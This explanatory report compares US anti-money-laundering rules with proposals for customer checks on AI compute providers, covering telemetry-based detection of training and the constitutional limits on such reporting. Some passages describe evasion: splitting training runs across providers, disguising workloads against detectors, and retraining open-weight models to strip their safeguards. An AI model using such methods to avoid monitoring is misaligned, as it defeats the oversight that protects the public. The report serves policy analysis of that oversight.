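# Lessons from anti-money-laundering rules for the oversight of AI compute

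## How banks came to watch their customers, and the proposals to have compute providers do the same

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require financial firms to help detect and prevent the disguising of criminal proceeds. A bank has to find out who its customers are, watch how they use their accounts, and tell the government when something looks wrong. The United States introduced its first such rules in 1970, and most countries now have their own.

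Since 2023, researchers, the US Commerce Department and Microsoft have proposed similar duties for compute providers, the companies that rent out data-center computing power, including the chips for training and running AI. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips. Most developers cannot afford to own and house that many, so they rent them. This makes a compute provider somewhat like a bank, since both are private businesses that strangers must deal with before doing something the government may want to know about.

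### What money laundering is

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Textbooks divide it into three stages, called placement, layering and integration. Suppose a drug dealer has $300,000 in small bills and wants to buy a house. In placement, he spends some months mixing the bills into the daily takings of a car wash he owns, so that they enter the bank as revenue. In layering, he makes the money harder to trace by having the car wash pay a foreign consultancy for advice it never gave. He secretly controls the consultancy, and has it wire the money to a third company. In integration, the third company lends him the price of the house, and he can use the loan agreement to explain how he paid for it.

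Real schemes are often less orderly. An embezzler whose money is already in a bank account, for example, has no cash to place. But the stages help explain the order in which the American rules grew. Large amounts of cash are conspicuous, and Congress went after cash first. Wire transfers between companies look much like ordinary business, so a bank has to know something about the customer to pick out the bad ones.

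### How the duties accumulated

American AML duties still rest on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. Under the act, banks had to keep records of their customers' dealings and file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever a customer's cash transactions exceeded $10,000 in a day. Banks could file these reports mechanically, without forming any view of the customer.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) draws lessons for AI from the history of bank regulation. It recounts that regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, filings across the industry rose sharply, and so did evasion. Customers began structuring, which means splitting an activity into parts so that each stays below a reporting threshold.

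Congress made laundering itself a federal crime in 1986, with the Money Laundering Control Act. Until then prosecutors had to charge the underlying crime or some breach of the reporting rules. The same act outlawed structuring. (Egan and Heim date that offense to 2001, when Congress in fact widened it.)

In 1989 the G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards and grades countries against them. FATF cannot make law, so its members write its 40 recommendations into their own. It publishes lists of the countries that fall short.

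The US Treasury set up a bureau called FinCEN in 1990 to analyze financial intelligence, and a 1992 act let the Treasury require banks to report suspicious transactions. Since 1996 banks have used a single form for this, the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a firm files when it suspects that a transaction is linked to crime. Unlike a CTR, which requires only arithmetic, a SAR requires somebody at the bank to decide that a customer's behavior does not make sense. Much of the later argument about AML rules concerns how well banks make that decision and what the government does with the reports.

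After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress turned the system toward terrorist financing, where the money may come from legal sources. The USA PATRIOT Act required banks to run formal programs for identifying customers, extended compliance programs to many other financial businesses, and let the Treasury restrict American banks' dealings with foreign banks or countries it considered a money-laundering concern. The most recent overhaul, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, directed regulators and firms to focus on the highest risks. It also required companies to tell FinCEN who owns them, though FinCEN exempted American companies in 2025.

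After half a century of additions, a US bank has these standing duties:

1. Identify the customer. Before opening an account for a person, the bank takes a name, address, date of birth and identification number.
2. Verify the identity, by checking those details against a document such as a passport or against independent databases.
3. Understand the customer. The bank works out what the customer wants the account for and what activity to expect. If the customer is a company, the bank asks for its beneficial owners, the human beings who in the end own or control it. Riskier customers get a closer look, which the trade calls enhanced due diligence.
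4. Monitor the account for activity that does not fit. In a large bank software raises the alerts and employees decide which ones matter.
5. Report. CTRs go in automatically. A SAR is generally due within 30 days after the bank detects the suspicious facts, and the bank may not tell the customer about it.
6. Keep records, in most cases for five years, so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened.
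7. Run a compliance program, with written procedures, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing.

The first three items are the know-your-customer (KYC) checks in the strict sense, the steps by which a firm establishes who a customer is and what the customer wants the service for. Writers on AI tend to use "KYC" for most of the list. Researchers and officials still dispute how much laundering the listed measures prevent.

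### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, began their proposal with a gap in American export controls. In October 2022 the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American cloud providers did not have to verify who their customers were.

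In July 2023, a bill in Congress proposed banning such rentals altogether. Egan and Heim argued that under a blanket ban, American providers would lose market share and Chinese developers would turn to suppliers that the US government could not observe. They also thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones. A provider can always see how much each customer is using and can cut off access at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or govern its use. The government would also learn from the checks who was building the most capable models, including developers in the United States.

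Under the scheme, the government would set a threshold in total computing operations, at first roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the day. (Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for the cost of training GPT-4.) Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's operations from its bill without looking at its code or data. Warnings would go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without going through the checks would lose access.

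The checks come almost directly from banking. The provider would collect the company's registration details and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and compare them with government registries. It would ask in general terms what the computing is for, and who else will use it if the customer plans to sublet. Afterwards it would watch for use that does not match the stated purpose, keep records, and report to the Commerce Department any customer that fits a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest criteria for the profile, including presence on a sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than the current leading models need. Customers from countries on the FATF's high-risk list would also fit the profile.

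The scheme is much narrower than the bank rules it is modeled on in two ways. A bank identifies every account holder, however small, while Egan and Heim would require full checks only at the frontier of AI development, where they expected to find a handful of models, and customers who could easily afford the checks. (They suggested that lighter identity checks could apply to cloud customers generally.) A bank also files a SAR based on its own suspicion, whereas a compute provider would report mostly according to criteria set by officials. Both choices should make the scheme cheaper and more predictable than bank compliance, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that it leaves gaps. Some specialized models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons need little computing power and would fall well below the threshold. The scheme also doesn't try to cover inference, the running of a model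 after its training.

Proponents of similar rules for compute providers use the history of bank oversight partly as a warning. They expect customers to try structuring, by dividing a training run into smaller jobs or spreading it across providers, and they cite the weak enforcement before 1985 as a reason to impose serious penalties early.

### The Commerce Department's draft rule

A government proposal followed within months. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft covered "infrastructure as a service", the industry's name for renting out servers on which customers run their own software.

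The draft combined two presidential orders with different aims. President Trump signed the first on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. Providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a reporting requirement. A provider would have to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer was renting capacity that could train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check identities and pass on the same kind of reports. According to FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, the reports would include the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address.

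The draft borrowed openly from banking, calling its identity checks a "Customer Identification Program", the term from US bank rules. The department could also bar or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in countries from which much hacking came, a power similar to the Treasury's under the USA PATRIOT Act. Providers could apply for exemption from the identity checks by showing that they had a good enough program of their own against abuse.

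The draft covered far more foreign customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, because its identity checks applied to renters of ordinary servers, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. Unlike their scheme, it excluded American customers, so the government could not have learned much from it about AI development at home.

The Commerce Department had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021 and received 21. According to them, providers at the time collected no uniform set of data about new customers and normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment. Most commenters expected substantial compliance costs. Some thought the checks would be futile because capable hackers would get around them.

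The comment period on the draft closed on April 29, 2024, and the rule then stalled. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order, which had called for the reports on AI training and the duties of foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as never finalized in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. The department has probably not completed the rule since, given what Microsoft was asking for at the end of 2026. A US rule on remote access to advanced chips has been in force since November 19, 2026, but it is an export control that works through licenses, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

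### Microsoft's request

Microsoft called for KYC checks on advanced AI in 2023, before Egan and Heim wrote. Its president, Brad Smith, renewed the call on December 8, 2026, as part of a wider plan for AI safety. He wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 (Constantin, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, 2026). Cloud providers would have to screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report questionable behavior (The News International, *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, 2026).

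Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would cover more than the earlier proposals. Providers would have to know who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute" and who is getting elevated access to high-risk capabilities of AI models. They would also have to establish who ultimately controls that access and keep monitoring for signs of evasion or serious misuse. Microsoft wants governments to agree on a common minimum standard for verifying customers and beneficial owners, monitoring, record-keeping and protected sharing of information. Together, these requirements cover almost everything in the seven duties of a bank. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a news item for IT staff, describes the checks as modeled on AML rules and adds that they would extend to intermediaries.

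Part of Smith's case concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Microsoft would exempt them from the government testing it wants for the most advanced models, Constantin reports, and Smith presents customer checks at the cloud provider as an extra safeguard for them. Once a developer has published its model, it can no longer refuse users, but a cloud provider can still refuse to rent them the chips to run or retrain a large copy.

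Microsoft is not a neutral party, since it owns one of the largest cloud businesses. According to KBY Technologies, it already runs risk-based checks on Foundry, its platform for AI models. Microsoft would therefore probably have less to do to comply with a general mandate than a rival with no such checks. The company does say that large providers should share their tools with smaller ones. The proposal's prospects are uncertain. KBY Technologies cites a Financial Times report that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and that even a bipartisan bill would probably be vetoed.

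### The decisions a compute rule would require

None of these proposals is detailed enough to run as it stands. Much depends on how far a provider can tell what its customers are doing with the chips. Beyond that, whoever drafts the rule has to decide:

1. which legal power allows the government to make a private company collect customer records and hand them over;
2. how much computing, measured in what way and over what period, makes a report due;
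3. how far the provider must go to find the people behind a corporate customer;
4. who checks the end user when the customer resells its access;
5. what a provider must report as suspicious, and on what evidence;
6. what providers may tell one another, and what the government tells them in return;
7. who supervises the providers, how much they leave to the providers' judgment, and what the penalties are;
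8. how much cost is acceptable, and what to do about customers whom providers turn away because checking them is not worth the trouble;
9. how to get other countries to apply the same rules, so that customers do not simply rent elsewhere;
10. how to measure whether the rule stops anything.

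## What a bank can see and what a compute provider can see

Governments gave anti-money-laundering duties to banks because most large sums pass through them and a payment record contains much of what an investigator wants to know. Most AI developers similarly depend on rented chips. But compute providers keep different records than banks do, and many compete with the customers they would have to watch.

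### Customers, crimes and speed

The largest American banks each have tens of millions of customers, so they rely on software to pick out the few payments an employee will look at. A compute provider would have far fewer cases if the rule covered only the largest rentals. President Biden's order on AI required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, meaning individual multiplications and additions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reaching this figure would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their top speed. At the H100's published speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips. Very few customers rent on that scale, so a provider could have staff study each of them.

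A lower threshold would cover many more companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, judged in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs.

Banks have the advantage of looking for something illegal. They seldom find out which crime produced the money, but they have learned from decades of prosecutions what laundering tends to look like. Training a large AI model is lawful, and a reckless developer's training run may look just like a careful one's. So a compute rule cannot simply require providers to report whatever looks criminal. It has to rely on criteria set by officials, as Egan and Heim's scheme does, and these would miss any danger the officials had not thought of.

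A compute provider has more time than a bank to act on a suspicion. An electronic transfer can take seconds, and a bank has up to 30 days to file a SAR, by which time the money may be far away. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips near full power for several days to several months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's demands on the power system. A provider that becomes suspicious in the second week can still ask the customer for an explanation and slow the work down while someone investigates, which is milder than closing the account. This advantage ends when the customer copies the finished model out of the data center, because the provider then loses control of it, as a bank does with money it has wired abroad.

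### What each firm has on file

For every payment, a bank knows the amount, the date and the other party, and often has a line about the purpose. It cannot see whether a consultant who received $50,000 gave any advice. But a wire transfer leaves a record at both the sending and the receiving bank, so an investigator can follow money from one to the next. By contrast, when a developer divides its work among three compute providers, nothing connects their records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), discussing customers who evade limits on compute, concludes that providers would probably need a shared platform to notice that a customer had divided its work.

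Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to learn what they record. All providers hold customer details such as names, billing addresses and IP addresses, much of which a customer can fake. For billing, they log which chips each customer has and for how many hours, which a customer can hardly falsify. They measure the power a cluster draws and the traffic between its machines to keep the equipment healthy. Some also measure how hard each chip is working.

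A bank sees the substance of a payment as part of its ordinary business. Compute providers do not normally look at a customer's code, training data or model, and their terms of service rule it out unless maintenance or the law requires it. They therefore have to infer what a customer is doing largely from how much computing the customer uses.

### Inferring the work from the meter

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can work out how much computing a customer has done and, for large jobs, what kind it was.

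A compute provider can calculate how much computation a customer used by multiplying the chip's top speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds, and the number of chips. Even if the provider knows nothing else, it knows that no single training run on those chips used more than this total. But it cannot tell from the total alone whether the customer did one large training run, did twenty small ones, or used a model to answer questions from the public.

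A provider can use patterns in chip use and network traffic to tell training from inference. In training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results, update the model and start again. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes. This produces steady, heavy use and regular bursts of traffic inside the cluster, with little traffic to the internet. The load from inference is more irregular because it depends on when users send requests.

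When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from research clusters, where software had identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centers. The researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate might be too high when an error means a false report to a regulator. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that still nobody had systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

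*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether software could detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips supply as standard, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 162 jobs on nine chip models, the software judged correctly 98.2% of the time whether a job was training. It mistook about 3% of other jobs for training. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how many customers a provider has to screen. Disguise lowered the accuracy, but the software still caught most kinds of disguise that were new to it. The largest jobs ran on eight chips, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on a cluster of many thousands.

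For the biggest customers, total computing use reveals little about whether a new model is in training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that its computing that year was split about equally between research and serving users. Much of the research share probably went to experiments, as it had in 2024. OpenAI's suppliers would therefore see enormous use every month, whether or not it was training a new model. To tell the difference, a provider would have to classify the individual jobs.

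Even a perfect classifier could show only that a customer is training a model, not whether the model is for translating novels or designing pathogens. Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot check such details without reading code or data. They see some hope in "confidential computing", which uses a sealed area of the chip. It might let a customer prove, for example, that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 this was not yet established in commercial use.

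### Misuse that needs few chips

A compute provider can see large training runs much more clearly than inference. Someone who wants help with fraud or hacking can download an open-weight model and run it on a single rented machine with eight chips, and to the provider they will look like any other small customer. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards is also hard to spot, because it takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to make the model.

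A compute provider might notice some misuse from the amount of computing it takes. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers the search for security holes in software, where models do better with more computing per problem. It leaves open whether an attacker would need enough computing to stand out from a provider's legitimate customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of oversight at the inference stage, cites an argument that capable open-weight models make control through compute partly obsolete, since people can run them without using one of the few big cloud companies. This argument is persuasive for small-scale misuse, but less so for running thousands of copies at once, which still takes many chips.

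The company that runs the model is often better placed than the compute provider to catch small-scale misuse. When a customer uses a model through its developer's service, the developer's systems process every request and can screen it for signs of crime. Microsoft's proposed checks on access to high-risk capabilities could catch such misuse, but a rule that covered only chip rental would miss it.

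### Providers that compete with their customers

A bank has a reason to be lenient with a profitable customer, but it is seldom in the same business as that customer, and US law largely keeps banks out of other industries. Compute providers are more likely to be in the same business as their customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All of them except Oracle also develop major AI models.

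Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own needs first and might "gain insight" into its business (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Fortune, October 2026). Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models. SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

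A provider that has invested in a developer, or depends on it for revenue, loses money if a report delays the developer's next model, and this could distort oversight. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the long run, rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers.

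A provider could also learn too much. In KYC checks, providers ask customers what they plan to do with their chips, and the answers would be valuable to a competitor. Cloud companies already get some of this information from their partners. The US Federal Trade Commission's summary of its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) lists AI development methods, partners' finances and customer usage among the things a cloud partner may see. A rule could reduce this problem by having developers report their plans directly to the government, while providers supply only usage totals as a check. Heim and colleagues suggest using providers' records in roughly this way, to validate what American developers report about themselves.

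### Owning the chips

People can avoid banks by using cash or cryptocurrency that they hold themselves. Similarly, an AI developer can avoid compute providers by owning its chips. Using cash costs a criminal nothing, but a cluster large enough to train a leading model costs billions of dollars, so this option is open mainly to the richest developers. They are also the ones most likely to build the most capable models.

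Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab already belong to companies with enormous stocks of chips, and SpaceX trains its models in its own data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic has begun to arrange data centers of its own and has signed five-year leases worth $125.2 billion. Outside partners will provide and run the sites, and the investment firms Macquarie and GIC will own some of the new American ones (Dina, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, 2026). A landlord that leases out a whole site may have no reason to log chip-hours. If the rule defines a compute provider as an ordinary cloud business, it could miss such an arrangement.

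Egan and Heim left in-house computing as an open question. Heim and colleagues later argued that a company should not escape the rules by treating its own use as internal. It is easy to write a rule that extends the duties to companies that own their compute, but each company would then be reporting on itself, using readings from its own software.

Researchers have started looking for measurements that do not depend on the owner's honesty. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An inspector using this method would need access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

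In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose detecting training by metering the power supply to a whole building. Large training runs make power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise they found made runs much harder to detect over five minutes, but an operator using it would need roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. They have not yet tested the method on a real data center, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

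Owners cannot easily hide large AI computing sites from governments because the sites use so much power. OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes, and even a site that used a tenth of that would be conspicuous. For companies that own their chips, a duty on the owner, backed by inspection, makes more sense than one modeled on the duties of banks.

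### The same start-up at both firms

Suppose that a two-year-old foreign company, unknown in the United States, opens an account at an American bank and rents 1,000 H100s from an American compute provider for 30 days. The company is not on any sanctions list, and export controls do not bar the rental. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the bill is $1.8 million. After a month, the bank and the provider might know the following.

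| | Bank | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified company details and the names of its beneficial owners | A contract, a billing address and IP addresses, perhaps unverified |
| Money | $3 million came in from a fund in a third country; $1.8 million went to the provider and the rest mostly to salaries | The customer paid its bill |
| Amount of computing | Only what the bill suggests | 720,000 chip-hours |
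| Kind of computing | Nothing | Probably three weeks of training, then inference |
| Purpose | What the customer said when it opened the account | What the customer told the sales staff |

If the chips ran at 34% of their top speed, they performed about 9 × 10^23 operations. That is less than 1% of the Biden order's threshold of 10^26, which the start-up would need more than nine years to reach at this rate. But Meta used about as many operations in 2023 to train its largest Llama 2 model. The same chips could also run dozens of copies of a much stronger open-weight model that someone else had trained.

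A rule based only on a threshold of 10^26 would not require the provider to report any of this. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) proposed that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute American providers rent to each region, partly to catch customers who deliberately keep their rentals small. The start-up's rentals would be included in those figures, but the start-up would not be named.

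The bank has more room for judgment. If it finds that the fund in the third country has no visible business, it can file a SAR on that suspicion alone. Egan and Heim also wanted compute providers to treat unclear funding as a warning sign, but here the provider has seen only a paid bill and would have to ask the start-up where the money came from.

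## The legal footing for making a private firm keep and hand over customer records

When a bank reports a customer, it gives the government private information without a warrant and, if it files a suspicious activity report (SAR), without telling the customer. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence. Bank reporting is lawful largely because the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that the Constitution does not protect customers' privacy in their bank's records. A compute rule would rest on the same decisions, but the Court has since limited their reach, most recently in June 2026.

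### The bank cases

A bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the BSA soon after it took effect. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The majority held that making a bank keep copies of checks was not a search or seizure, because the government sees nothing until it makes a separate legal demand. Reports of large cash transactions do give the government information, but the majority held that banks could be required to file them because the bank is itself a party to the transactions, a business has a weaker claim to privacy than a person, and the reports covered a reasonably limited class of dealings. The Court did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the depositors had said they made cash transactions that large. Two justices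 in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions.

Justice Douglas, dissenting, wrote that a person's checks reveal their doctors, political allies and religion. Justice Marshall thought that forcing a bank to copy checks for the government's benefit was already a seizure. He also thought customers would never be able to challenge it in time. A complaint was premature while the bank only held the copies, and it would be too late once the government asked for them because the records would count as the bank's.

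Two years later *United States v. Miller* (1976) proved him right. Federal agents investigating an unregistered whiskey still in Georgia had subpoenaed Mitchell Miller's records from two banks, which complied without telling him. He lost by seven votes to two. The majority's reasoning, now called the third-party doctrine, runs as follows:

1. A customer voluntarily gives information to the bank, whose employees see it in the ordinary course of business.
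2. Anyone who reveals their affairs to another takes the risk that the other will tell the government.
3. A person who has taken that risk has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the information.
4. The government conducts a search only if it intrudes on such an expectation, so it needs no warrant to get the records from the bank.

Miller objected that the banks had the copies only because the BSA required them to keep records. The majority thought this made no difference. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that customers hardly hand over their information voluntarily, since nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account. He drew on a California ruling that had protected bank records under the state's own constitution.

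*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the doctrine to telephone companies. Police suspected a man of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her, so they had the phone company record the numbers he dialed from home. The Court ruled 5–3 for the police, reasoning that callers know the company can log numbers for billing. Marshall dissented again, this time against the second and third steps. He argued that taking a risk implies having a choice, and that someone who tells a company something for one purpose need not expect the company to share it with others for other purposes.

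### Congress's answer to *Miller*

Congress restored some privacy in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally obtain the customer's consent or use a formal instrument, such as a subpoena or a warrant. An agency that uses a subpoena must usually notify the customer, who then has 10 days, or 14 if the notice came by mail, to ask a court to block the request.

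The act has large exceptions. It does not apply to reports that another federal law requires, such as CTRs and SARs, so millions of BSA reports reach the government every year without the procedure an agent must follow to get one person's statements. Grand jury subpoenas, the kind the agents used against Miller, are mostly exempt too. The act also protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, not companies, and the customers of a compute rule would mostly be companies.

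### Where the courts have drawn limits

The firm that holds the records has rights of its own. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because a hotel that refused could face criminal charges before any neutral decision-maker had reviewed the demand. The hotels had not contested the duty to keep the register. The city could instead have used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval and a hotel can challenge before complying.

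How *Patel* applies to standing reports is open to dispute. In 2019 a federal judge in New York relied partly on it when he temporarily blocked a city ordinance that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data on their hosts every month. A compute provider facing a similar duty would cite that ruling, and the government would cite *Shultz*. The government's position would be stronger if the reports covered only a few very large rentals.

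The main change for customers came with *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone. The Supreme Court found that such records fell between its decisions on tracking people's movements and its decisions on bank and phone records. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply the third-party doctrine, and held that the police needed a warrant for a week or more of such data.

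The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 meters of it. Six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, even though it covered only two hours, but they left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Kagan's majority opinion applied two tests from *Carpenter*: how revealing the records are, and whether the customer has truly shared them, in the normal sense of wanting the company to see or use them. The third-party doctrine did not cover Google's location records under either test, because they trace a person's movements in detail and arise from ordinary phone use. Kagan added that users reasonably regard the records as their own, like emails, documents and photographs stored on Google's servers.

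Lawyers disagree about how much of *Miller* still applies. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, said that it remains good law but that he could find no principled way to set its limits. Payment cards are about as indispensable as phones, and bank records can also show whether someone has seen a psychiatrist. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (TeachPrivacy blog, 2026) expects the third-party doctrine to become "very narrow and rarely applicable". He thinks it may no longer cover records that chronicle a person's life, that come from a service people cannot do without, or that customers regard as their own.

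The majority did not overrule *Miller*. It contrasted location data with the more limited information in bank and phone records. Solove may well be right about where the Court is heading, but lower courts have to follow *Miller* until the Supreme Court says otherwise.

The closest recent case to a compute rule concerns cryptocurrency. In 2016 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded records from the exchange Coinbase, including transaction logs, know-your-customer files and records of alerts from the exchange's AML system, according to the First Circuit's *Harper v. Werfel* (2024). A court narrowed the demand to basic identity details and account activity for about 14,000 customers with large transactions. One of them, James Harper, sued. The First Circuit held that *Miller* defeated his claim, even if he had given Coinbase the information for a limited purpose (Baker McKenzie, *There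 Is Nothing Wrong with the IRS Serving John Doe Summonses*, 2024).

Harper (2025) then asked the Supreme Court whether the doctrine should cover records that a customer owns by contract. The Court refused to hear the case on June 30, 2025, a year before *Chatrie*. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's ruling, and Harper's ownership argument would carry more weight today. His case also shows that agencies seek records collected for other purposes. Tax collectors or immigration officials could similarly want a compute provider's customer files unless Congress restricted their use.

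The Fourth Amendment has played a smaller part in the litigation over FinCEN's 2025 order on small cash transactions near the Mexican border. In *Texas Association of Money Services*, a Texas trial court found that the order likely violated the amendment. But the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on the order in July 2026 because FinCEN had probably needed to invite public comment first, and it declined to address the Fourth Amendment (McDermott, *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO*). The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas block in December, also finding a likely breach of rulemaking law, according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). An agency that writes a compute rule in a hurry could lose in the same way, even if its constitutional position is sound.

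### Three kinds of compute record

**Identity and billing data** look most like the records in *Miller*. The customer gives its name, address and payment details to the provider, whose staff use them to send bills. These details reveal little about anyone's private life. The names of beneficial owners are slightly different, because many providers would collect them only if the law required it. Miller raised the same objection about his checks, and it failed. A challenge on customers' behalf would be even weaker if the rule covered only foreign customers, as the Commerce Department's draft did. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection to the United States.

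Usage volumes resemble the dialed numbers in *Smith*. Customers know that a provider has to count chip-hours to charge for them. The total may reveal a company's commercial plans, but those are far less intimate than the details that troubled the Court in *Carpenter*. The log also belongs to the provider, and the customer cannot edit or delete it. Most developers have to rent their chips, so they could argue, as Brennan did about bank accounts, that they have no real choice. But *Chatrie* concerned what ordinary people cannot avoid in daily life, and a court would have to stretch it to cover a company renting thousands of chips.

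More detailed measurements carry more legal risk. Software like Rahman and Tajdari's infers what a customer is doing from readings taken every second. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that a city-run utility searched homes when it read their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the pattern can show what goes on inside. The court allowed the readings because the city collected them to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. The same readings would probably get less protection at a data center, which is not a home. Logs showing when a particular person used a chatbot would be harder to defend.

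**Stored data and code** look like the private papers in *Chatrie*. A provider keeps them on its machines but does not normally read them, and its customers do not expect it to. Kagan's remark about documents on Google's servers was not needed to decide the case, but an appeals court had held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that police need a warrant for emails held by a provider. Justice Gorsuch would reach a similar result through property law. He agreed with the outcome in *Chatrie* because the user could edit and delete his location records, and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorized access. Cloud customers usually have comparable rights over their files.

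Having the provider inspect customers' files would not solve the problem. Gorsuch's opinion cites an established rule that a search by a private party can count as a government search if the party is acting as the government's instrument. If a regulation forced providers to scan customers' code for dangerous projects, courts could treat the scan the same way. Egan and Heim's scheme, which counts operations without opening files, is legally much safer.

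### The Stored Communications Act

Even where the Constitution allows a report, a statute may forbid it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, a description that fits most compute providers. They may not voluntarily give the government a customer's files or even records about the customer, apart from exceptions such as consent and emergencies that threaten life. Investigators have to use a legal demand, and what they need depends on the record:

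| Record | What investigators need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, IP address, length and type of service, means of payment | A subpoena, which some agencies can issue themselves |
| Other records about the customer, probably including detailed usage logs | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation |
| Files and messages | In practice, a warrant |

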